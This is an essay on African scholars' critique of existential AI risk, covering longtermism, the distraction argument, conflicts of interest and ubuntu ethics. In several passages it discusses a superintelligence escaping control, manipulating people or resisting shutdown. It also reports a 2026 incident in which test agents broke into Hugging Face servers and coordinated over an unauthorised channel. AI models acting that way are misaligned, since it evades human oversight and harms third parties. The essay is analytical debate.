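# The African critique of existential AI risk: present harms first

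## What existential AI risk means and how African scholars came to contest it

An existential risk from artificial intelligence is a risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. International policymakers took up the issue in 2023, and a number of African scholars and officials have objected to the attention it gets. Their position, the present-harms-first critique, is that the damage AI systems and their supply chains already do deserves priority over existential risk in research, funding and law. These present harms include exploited labour, biased software and data extraction, which means taking data from people or countries without fair consent, control or return. Much of the disagreement is between the Global North (richer, mostly industrialised countries) and the Global South (poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones).

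### Existential and catastrophic risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he graded dangers by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would suffer) and probability. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable, meaning people can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning they are killed or irreversibly crippled. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide and permanent enslavement are local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes cases where human life continues but its development stops for good, even if nobody dies.

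Bostrom and Milan Ćirković later described existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, and Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) adopt that account in *AI and the falling sky*. A world war with conventional weapons would be a catastrophe, but humanity could eventually recover, so Bostrom does not count it as existential. He grants that such events are tragic for the people they strike, but says that for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters on a list that includes the First World War and AIDS are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". This standard might understandably seem wrong to people on a continent that lived through the slave trade and colonial conquest, both of which count as local on Bostrom's scale.

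In 2002, AI was one of many existential risks that Bostrom listed. He loosely ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden ways for humanity to end, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans might be living. In his example, someone asks a machine vastly more intelligent than humans to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

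Much of the moral argument for putting such scenarios first comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill, who popularised it, belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can on the best available evidence. If future people count, and there could be a great many of them, extinction would destroy far more than the lives of everyone now alive, so even a small cut in its probability can look more valuable than a large present benefit. But a person can fear extinction solely for the sake of people now alive, and Jecker and colleagues accept that longtermists are not logically bound to believe in AI catastrophe.

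### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and part of the dispute is whether it covers social harms. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, define it to include ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as existential ones. The field began with a narrower focus. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence built by current methods would escape human control and cause extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, then turned these worries into engineering questions, such as how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

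AI ethics came from other traditions, including critical theory and the social study of science. When a system fails, safety researchers often look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers often look for an institution that has automated an old inequality. Both fields began to take shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and the two main ethics conferences date from 2018.

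The two fields have had little to do with each other since. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from major conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field's concerns, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were more likely to do so. Both studies rely on automated sorting, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the divide is too large to be an artefact of the method.

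The two camps also tend to focus on different kinds of risk. Safety researchers have concentrated on model risk, which comes from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or aiding cyberattacks. Their main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ethics researchers have paid more attention to deployment risk, which arises when a system is used with particular institutions, languages and people. An example is a facial recognition system trained on unrepresentative faces and now used to monitor the streets of Kampala. Structural risk, which includes slow, large-scale dangers such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or loss of human oversight, is harder to assign to either camp. The African literature covers the first two of these dangers extensively.

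### Extinction enters policy in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The word "extinction" does not appear in it, and its signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

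The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), co-wrote the critique. She and her co-authors objected to the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replying that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and companies. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Funding was also an issue. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Reuters identified Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

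On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta did. The center added in the press release that the harms people already feel across the world must also be addressed, but the statement itself, which made the headlines, did not mention them.

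Governments followed on 1 and 2 November, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, but they did not mention extinction. They also called fairness, bias mitigation and privacy critically important, but their joint agenda dealt with frontier AI.

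Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African Union members, out of 55, on the UK government's official list of summit attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). South Africa and Egypt are missing, though the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is listed. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* names two ministers who attended, Bosun Tijani of Nigeria and Paula Ingabire of Rwanda. It quotes part of Tijani's speech, in which he described AI as a chance to widen access to knowledge and asked for its development to be safe, ethical and inclusive. Kenya had a more immediate AI problem that autumn. Its government had recently barred Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, from enrolling new users while it investigated privacy and security concerns. Worldcoin's founders included Sam Altman, who had signed the extinction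 statement as head of OpenAI.

### The African scholarship that came first

African criticism of the AI industry was by then several years old and had begun with concerns other than human extinction. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, wrote one of its best-known statements as a doctoral student at University College Dublin. She presented the argument at a machine learning workshop in *Algorithmic Colonization* (Birhane, 2019) and made it at length in a journal article, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020).

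Birhane argues that Western technology companies now seek the kind of control over African societies that colonial states once took by force. They gain it by owning the digital infrastructure, and their motive is profit, whereas the older colonialism was driven by governments. In 2016, for instance, Facebook announced that it would map the population density of most of Africa using satellite images and population data. In her view, the company was appointing itself an authority on the continent's people and treating them as raw material.

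Imported systems may also fit badly. Birhane compares them to mammograms, which work in rich countries but do little to cut breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, the disease is more advanced by the time they see a doctor, and treatment is scarce. Imports weaken local industry, and the profits go abroad. Nigeria, she reports, imports 90% of its software. Kenya's lending apps judge borrowers by their phone data, and two of the most prominent operate from California.

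Birhane criticises the business model of the large companies and says she is not rejecting AI, or even Western AI. She praises a model that detects cassava disease, built by a Kenyan researcher and her team. Most of her cases come from journalism and other scholars' studies, and the Nigerian figure comes from a campaign group's web page, so the article is more useful as a framework than as a measurement of harm. It does not mention extinction. The closest she comes is warning against seeing AI as a godlike thing that "learns independent of those that create it". She insists that people make, control and answer for every system, which leaves little room for the idea that the machine itself is the danger.

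*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) makes a similar argument from inside the industry. Shakir Mohamed, who is South African, and William Isaac worked at DeepMind in London, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement three years later. Marie-Therese Png was at Oxford. The paper starts from coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and argues that algorithms can continue those patterns. One example is the treatment of data workers, many of them in former colonies, whom companies pay to label, rate or moderate the material behind AI systems. Another is the testing of products in countries with weak laws. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. The paper proposes that AI researchers question their own assumptions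 as part of their technical work, learn from the communities they usually set out to teach, and build political solidarity with them.

Mohamed and colleagues mention existential risk briefly in their paper. They write that early ethical guidelines, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017, focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. They call both issues critical, but object that the guidelines left out the fact that such risks reach conflict zones in developing countries first, and the question of whose values the guidelines represented. Their objection is much milder than those critics made after 2023. The pause letter later cited the same Asilomar principles in its opening paragraph.

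Neither of these founding texts came from an African university, so "African scholars" is used broadly here. It covers people who work on the continent, people of African origin who work elsewhere, as Birhane, Gebru and Mohamed did, and, as allies, writers from other places who make a similar case. Many papers combine these groups. Segun and colleagues describe themselves as researchers and practitioners from Africa, and their affiliations range from the University of Cape Town and Kwame Nkrumah University in Ghana to Oxford, Cambridge and Luxembourg. An essay written in Dublin or London is weak evidence of what people in Lagos or Kigali think, though where it was written doesn't affect whether its argument is right.

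Three positions have come out of this history. Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, Atuire, a Ghanaian philosopher, and their colleagues make the distraction claim, a factual claim that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. Singh and Vale, writing from universities in Edinburgh and Leiden, argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that the military, economic and environmental damage AI does to Southern populations is already existential in magnitude. Segun and colleagues put immediate and long-term dangers on one agenda, which is a form of the compatibility reply that work on present harms and on existential risk can proceed together, and may help each other. Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much future people count, and data cannot settle it. But much of it is about facts: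 how data workers fare, how much damage biased systems and data extraction do in Africa, whether concern about extinction takes money or attention from anything else, how likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether it would spare a continent that builds almost none of the frontier models.

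## The argument that extinction talk diverts attention from present harms

The distraction claim is about cause and effect, and on its own it gives nobody a reason to change priorities. Firefighters who rush to a burning chemical plant leave a burning shed alone, and few people would call that a mistake. To conclude that present harms should come first, critics need several more premises, which they seldom set out together. In its strongest form the argument runs roughly as follows:

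1. Attention, money, research time and room for new laws are limited, so when one AI problem gets more of them, the others usually get less.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share, larger than the evidence for the danger warrants.
3. The people who lead that talk gain money, status or influence from it, so nobody should take their sense of priorities on trust.
4. The cost falls on people whom AI already harms, many of them in poorer countries, and they have little say in the matter.
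5. People alive now have a claim to help that the interests of possible future people do not cancel.

If all five hold, research, funding and law should deal with present harms first. Jecker and colleagues come closest to defending the whole set. Caesar Atuire, who holds posts at the University of Ghana and at Oxford, is the only African among the five co-authors. Nancy Jecker has a second affiliation at the University of Johannesburg, and the other three work in Canada and the United States. Much of the rest of the case comes from Montreal, California and London.

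### How finite attention works

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the clearest account of why concern about one danger would take attention away from another. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar wrote it for the magazine *Noema* in 2023, in reply to the one-sentence extinction statement. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three are academics in Montreal.

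The argument starts with institutions. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, academics cannot study every danger at once, and funders have to choose what to support. Public attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another, so the public tends to focus on a few subjects at a time. Stories about human extinction have an obvious advantage in competing for that attention.

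They also argue that rules meant to prevent extinction can conflict with work on present harms. If a government restricts the open release of models and training data because it fears that an AI system will escape onto the internet, the restriction could also hinder efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies. If researchers have to fill in forms about how their work might contribute to extinction, they may think less about whether their results are reproducible and whether their models amplify social biases. This is a better argument than the one from scarcity, because a bigger budget would not remove the conflict.

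Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but putting known harms first does not weaken work on existential risk. Scarce resources alone can't justify this asymmetry, because if two of a ministry's ten officials investigate biased welfare software, those two are not investigating rogue AI. The claim also depends on the belief that work on present harms protects against extinction. In support of that belief, they argue that a superintelligent system would need people until machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, and that people would see each of those steps coming and could stop it. If the system tried to manipulate humans into helping it, they argue, the best defence would be the one people already need against AI-assisted scams.

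Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of these philosophers work in Belgium, and one, Risto Uuk, is employed by the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They reply that a superintelligence would by definition plan and persuade better than people do. It could make money on financial markets or talk people into giving it what it needed, so a checkpoint that relies on people noticing and refusing may fail. The asymmetry therefore rests on a forecast about machines that nobody has built, which is a problem for an argument that objects to speculation.

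The finite-attention argument also depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. They think extinction by a rogue AI is also "extremely unlikely", and they compare fear of it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every ordinary concern. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who defends AI safety with tiny probabilities and enormous numbers, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the probability is one in ten, who could agree that attention is scarce and conclude that extinction deserves more of it.

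Their conclusion is milder than the article's title. They want some research on existential risk to continue, and object only to ranking that risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that the extinction debate has diverted attention from present harms.

### Conflicts of interest and who speaks for humanity

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as profit, tends to bias a person's judgement about a primary one, such as public safety. Jecker and colleagues argue that technology executives have this conflict when they lead public debate about the ethics of AI, since they make money from AI. Some of the bias may be unconscious, because the most powerful companies are in rich Western countries and their staff may favour the worries common there without noticing. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review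 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third and no African or South American country appeared. But the review covered AI ethics in general, so it shows that Africa was missing from the whole conversation, including the parts about fairness. It does not show that talk of extinction had pushed Africa out.

Jecker and colleagues make a similar complaint about longtermists. William MacAskill asks his readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would then want people to do today. He calls this the standpoint of all humanity, but the people who speak for it are a much smaller group. *Time* magazine described the typical effective altruist in 2022 as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. Jecker and colleagues fear that such a group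 will build its own biases into AI systems and leave disadvantaged people no better off. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would buy anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt".

Srinivasan's example is weak because GiveWell, which the same article lists among the movement's charities, is best known for sending donors' money to malaria programmes, many of them in Africa. MacAskill offers better evidence for the argument when he concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from present concerns, including the plight of the global poor, to preventing existential risk. But he was describing what the doctrine implies, which may differ from what its followers fund.

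The deepest objection concerns epistemic justice, meaning fairness in who gets to produce knowledge and whose beliefs receive credit. Longtermism and effective altruism are meant to apply to everyone, but they grew out of utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being impartially. Jecker and colleagues call this a characteristically Western starting point. In many other traditions, moral reasoning begins with a person's ties to family, neighbours and community, and helping them is part of what "good" means, whether or not it increases total well-being worldwide. People who propose an ethic for all humankind should at least have heard from people in these traditions.

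That seems right, and it is a good reason to widen the debate. But African researchers who join it may still decide that extinction matters a great deal, as Segun and colleagues did when they put long-term dangers on their African agenda.

Some people on the other side also have conflicts of interest. The *Noema* article argues against controlling AI research as tightly as nuclear research, and one of its four authors is a Google executive. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and that many predictions about its future were speculative. Meta was no keener on strict rules for powerful models than any other developer. Paolo Corsico discusses such conflicts in *Existential risk and the justice turn in bioethics*, a commentary on Jecker and colleagues' article. He thinks readers are entitled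 to know who is arguing, which is why journals publish declarations of interest. He also notes that journals often hide authors' names from reviewers so that they judge only the argument. Both practices make sense, and together they suggest that a conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim carefully but not evidence that it is false.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Some critics go further and say that fear of extinction helps sell AI. Timnit Gebru made a version of this argument in June 2023 at RightsCon, a digital rights conference. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she saw the extinction narrative as a diversion created by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and she doubted the credibility of those who had switched from praising the technology to warning about it. She was now questioning the motives of the people giving the warnings, which went beyond the reply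 to the pause letter that she and her co-authors had published in March.

*The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026) makes the argument more carefully. It appeared in *Africa Is a Country*, an African website about the continent's politics and culture, though Richard Seymour is a London-based writer who is not African. He was responding to events of that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

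Seymour's explanation is "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds hype and feeds on it. Anyone who warns that a product could end the world is also telling investors that it is enormously powerful. The warning can even be used to justify building the product, on the grounds that reckless people will build it first if conscientious people hold back. Such talk has not lowered Anthropic's valuation, which Seymour puts at $965 billion. His version of the argument is harder to dismiss than Gebru's because he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Evidence of their sincerity does not rebut it, since a company can profit from an employee's honest fear.

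The evidence for a commercial effect is weaker. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, released *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay warning about AI. The magazine calls the essay a pitch deck for investors. But negotiations over a sum that size had very likely begun before the essay came out. The timing suggests that the warning did not frighten investors away, but it does not show that the warning attracted them, since a company whose products sell well would attract investors anyway.

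There are also reasons to think such warnings are bad for business. Swoboda and colleagues point to tobacco and energy companies, whose executives usually played down the dangers of what they sold. A company that frightens the public also invites regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Hubinger wrote his post. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how their lawyers would word the possible end of civilisation in the risk section of their offering documents. Commentators disagreed about whether Hubinger's post was a terrible public relations mistake or clever marketing.

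History counts against the strongest form of the claim, that companies invented the fear of extinction. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence among the main threats to humanity in 2002, which supports Krueger's point. Commercial motives cannot explain where the warning came from, though they might explain why companies repeat it and why it spreads so widely.

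Seymour's second argument is about the word "goal". In his view, a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. Researchers, he argues, say it has goals because this helps them predict what it will do, but then start treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as survival. This is a fair warning about language, but it weakens the extinction argument less than he thinks. A system that reliably resists being switched off is a problem for the people trying to switch it off, whether or not it has any inner purpose.

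Seymour's example is an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, and Seymour concludes that they did as they were told and that "nothing went rogue". But METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated over an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined in. Seymour is right to blame OpenAI for carelessness, but that does not make the agents' behaviour an ordinary case of following instructions.

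### Gebru and Torres on the ideology of general AI

Gebru and the American philosopher Émile P. Torres take a different approach in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence, and they trace the wish to a group of overlapping beliefs they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to give people very long lives, new senses and greater intelligence. Torres explained the acronym at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, saying that the same names kept turning up in several of the movements and that listing every connection had become unmanageable.

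Gebru said at the same event that her main interest was eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The abstract, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* reproduces, traces the pursuit of general AI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people that drove eugenicists remain widespread among those trying to build general AI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers escape accountability by talking about "safety" and about benefiting humanity.

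Gebru and Torres argue that the people who warn about superintelligence and the people who promise it will bring utopia belong to the same movement, and that the dispute between them crowds out everyone else. Jecker and colleagues make a different distraction claim, that extinction gets too much attention compared with other problems, whereas Gebru and Torres think the whole project that produced both the hope and the fear is discreditable.

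An idea with ugly origins can still be true, so this history doesn't disprove the danger of extinction. It is more relevant to the other half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's "potential". Someone has to decide what that potential is, and people whose grandparents were classed as inferior by colonial officials have good reason to ask who will decide. The label "TESCREAL" is also open to doubt. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether it is informative when the beliefs it covers are only loosely connected.

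Many people who fear that a superintelligence will kill everyone would agree with the paper's practical advice. Gebru and Torres say that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to give up on general AI and work on defined tasks.

### The people already harmed

Jecker and colleagues name five present harms of AI: biased algorithms, invented facts, displaced creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. Most of their examples come from rich countries. A US federal court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on the patient's race or gender. Their main African example is Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access. According to World Economic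 Forum figures from 2018, a US household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average Mozambican household generated none. Developers train AI systems on such data, so people absent from it risk being marginalized further.

Data workers do not appear on the list. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a shorter and angrier piece by the same five authors, mentions labour exploitation once, in passing. The article is therefore good evidence that AI harms somebody now, but it gives little evidence of how much of the harm falls on Africans. Birhane's work on lending apps and imported software is more directly relevant. Her emphasis on human responsibility also suggests another problem with talk about rogue machines, which is that blaming the machine can draw attention away from the company that built it.

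Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists to show that informed people share their priorities. Sixty-nine percent said AI tools could lead researchers to rely on patterns they do not understand, and 58% said results could entrench bias. However, the poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is weak evidence of how the scientists would rank extinction risk.

The article also argues that talk of extinction by AI crowds out two other subjects. The first is existential risks unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant microbes. The authors find it inconsistent to halt AI development over a speculative danger while doing little about these. They say such threats are "conspicuously absent" from most discussion of AI's existential risk, though the one-sentence extinction statement they quote names pandemics and nuclear war. The second is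 AI's benefits, including halicin and abaucin, two new antibiotics that scientists found with its help. These benefits are worth weighing, but they are a reason to build more AI, and many present-harms-first critics would not welcome that argument.

### Future people in African relational ethics

The last of the five premises, the moral one, is aimed mainly at the longtermists' arithmetic about future people. In *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), Emma Tumilty of the University of Texas Medical Branch calls that arithmetic a trick that lets abstract and uncertain benefits for an unlimited number of people outweigh concrete harms to living ones. She says it also conveniently suits the status and profits of those who use it. Jecker and colleagues add that people who never exist, because AI has wiped out their would-be ancestors, are not wronged by never having existed.

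Even if all of this is correct, an AI that ended humanity would kill everyone alive at the time. At Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade, the expected death toll among the roughly eight billion people now living is 800 million, including around 150 million in Africa. His figure may be far too high, but anyone who accepts even a tenth of it can favour living people as strongly as they like and still regard extinction as urgent. The argument therefore depends much less on giving priority to living people, and much more on the probability of extinction, than critics tend to assume.

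Jecker and colleagues look for a better foundation in African philosophy, particularly ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become fully human through their relationships with others. They draw on Thaddeus Metz, who was born in the United States, and Kevin Behrens, both philosophers who have worked in South Africa. They cite Metz for the idea that each member of a group gains a "superlative value" by belonging to it, so it may be wrong to sacrifice one member for the sake of many. They describe ubuntu as a "family first" ethic that permits some partiality towards present people.

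The second step does not follow from the first. The idea they take from Metz limits what a community may do to its members. It forbids sacrificing one person to make many safer, but it does not imply that living people matter more than those who come after them. That conclusion would require treating living people as family and future people as strangers.

Behrens's account supports the opposite conclusion. As Jecker and colleagues report it, African philosophy tends to regard past, present and future generations as a single collective, with "a sense of family or community" running through all of them. If so, a rule that puts family first covers descendants too. Their claim as relatives may be weaker than that of a hungry child next door, since even within a family some people are closer than others.

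This view supports concern about extinction rather strongly. Extinction would kill every living member of the community and leave nobody to remember the dead or receive what the living had meant to pass on. Even if the family means only one's own lineage and not humankind, every lineage would end at once. The argument that people who never exist cannot be wronged also looks weaker here, because ending the line could wrong the community as a whole, including its ancestors.

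Longtermists base their concern about extinction on the number of future people. The African view does not support this reason, because obligations within a family come from the relationship, and a grandmother does not owe her descendants more because there may be trillions of them. The limit on sacrificing members also still applies, so nobody could justify exploiting data workers in Nairobi as a way to make AI safe for future generations. Together, these two ideas support an ethic that treats extinction as very serious but does not permit sacrificing the living poor to prevent it. This ethic conflicts with the partiality towards the present that Jecker and colleagues derive from ubuntu, but it fits their suggestion elsewhere in the article that building solidarity among people now could strengthen solidarity between generations.

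Psychologists have found some support for that suggestion. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) note that hardly anyone has tested the charge that longtermists neglect the present. In a related paper, Syropoulos and colleagues report that people with stronger longtermist beliefs are less inclined to dehumanise outsiders and identify more with their own community, their compatriots and humanity as a whole. These findings concern attitudes, and a person can feel warmly towards strangers abroad and still give all their money to AI research. They are therefore better evidence against the suspicion that longtermists are callous than against the worry about budgets.

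### The exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

Two of the same psychologists and the philosopher Brian Earp wrote one of several replies to Jecker and colleagues that the journal published. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) opens by quoting MacAskill, who says that future people count, and Torres, who calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

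Law and colleagues concede a good deal to the critics. "Strong" longtermism, the version in which future needs arguably take precedence over present ones, could in an extreme case permit or even require people to harm large numbers of the living to benefit a sufficiently large future population. Many critics find that conclusion absurd and dangerous. Law and colleagues instead propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that weighs future risks together with present needs and draws on more than one ethical tradition. Their proposal is close to what Behrens's community of generations would require, though none of the three authors works in Africa.

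Among other commentators, Leonard Fleck agreed that extinction diverts attention, and called a focus on it ethically dangerous in health care, where AI already raises urgent questions of justice. Hongnan Ye argued that present inequities should take priority because the purpose of medicine is to relieve suffering and make health more equal. Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng argued that the distraction claim should treat attention and money separately, because extinction seems to dominate discussion but has not received resources to match. They also proposed that if extinction gets people to listen, ethicists should take the opportunity to tell them about the rest of AI ethics.

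The original authors replied in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), and the title shows that they had kept their position. They agreed with many of the commentators' points and said that some commentators had raised concerns they had not considered. The two-page reply focused on the tension between existential risk and justice in the present, and took up Corsico's suggestion that this tension is part of a wider shift within bioethics.

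Their position was less one-sided than that title from the start. Jecker told the University of Washington's newsroom that people should approach existential risks with a "balanced risk assessment" that includes today's risks, and the original article ends by calling for a "wide-angle lens" that takes AI's existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the shorter piece, contains no such call and is the purer example of the present-harms-first critique. It says the remedy for bias and exploitation is to work with the people who have been left behind, not to gaze at the distant future. The original article recommends taking four things seriously: extinction by AI, extinction by other means, present harms and AI's possible benefits. It does not say how a government or foundation with a limited budget should divide its money among them.

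## The argument that present harms are themselves existential

Jecker and colleagues accept Bostrom's definition of existential risk and dispute only how much attention the risk deserves. Other critics dispute the definition itself, arguing that AI already does existential damage to people in poorer countries and that the usual definition excludes this damage because it counts only catastrophes that strike humanity as a whole. If they are right, some present harms are existential risks, so nobody has to choose between existential risk and present harms.

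### Hazards in the Global South

Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale, then doctoral candidates in Edinburgh and Leiden, made this argument in a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of AI. They complain that people picture existential risks as "one-hit knock-outs", such as an asteroid or a runaway superintelligence. They argue that whether an event destroys a population also depends on how weak the population's defences are and how many of its members are exposed. They conclude that people in the Global South already face military, economic and environmental risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that worry Bostrom.

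Part of the military hazard comes from autonomous weapons, which richer countries develop and use mostly against people in poorer ones. Singh and Vale point to American and Israeli operations in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa. They also cite a 2021 report by United Nations experts on Libya, who described weapons with a "fire, forget and find" capability attacking retreating troops and supply convoys. Not all of their evidence concerns AI, since one of their sources on civilian deaths is a 2012 study of drones that human pilots flew by remote control. The hazard has grown since they wrote. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed in July 2026 for worldwide controls on AI as chips designed for civilian use moved to battlefields where "killer robots" were already the norm.

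The economic hazard is automation. Companies moved work to poorer countries because labour was cheap there, and if machines become cheaper still, the work may disappear from places with weak safety nets. Singh and Vale give the example of call centres in countries such as the Philippines. They quote a 2021 news report that the industry used bots less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and almost 25% by then. They infer that many people will lose their income and that this will threaten their survival. The figure measures only bot use, so it is weak evidence of job losses and weaker evidence of a threat to survival.

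Poorer countries supply many of the raw materials for AI hardware and receive much of the world's electronic waste, and their regulators often lack the money to control either trade. Singh and Vale expect the environmental damage to drive people from their homes. They do not estimate how much of the mining or waste is due to AI rather than to phones and computers in general.

Their most interesting argument uses Bostrom's own categories against him. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides existential risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that people achieve only a small part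 of the value that was possible, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put it right later. One of his examples is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused.

Singh and Vale propose that if humanity escapes a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but in doing so causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations, that future should probably count as a flawed realisation too. They also dislike that Bostrom includes colonising space in the potential humanity stands to lose. They see this as a wish to keep accumulating capital by the same methods that now impoverish the South.

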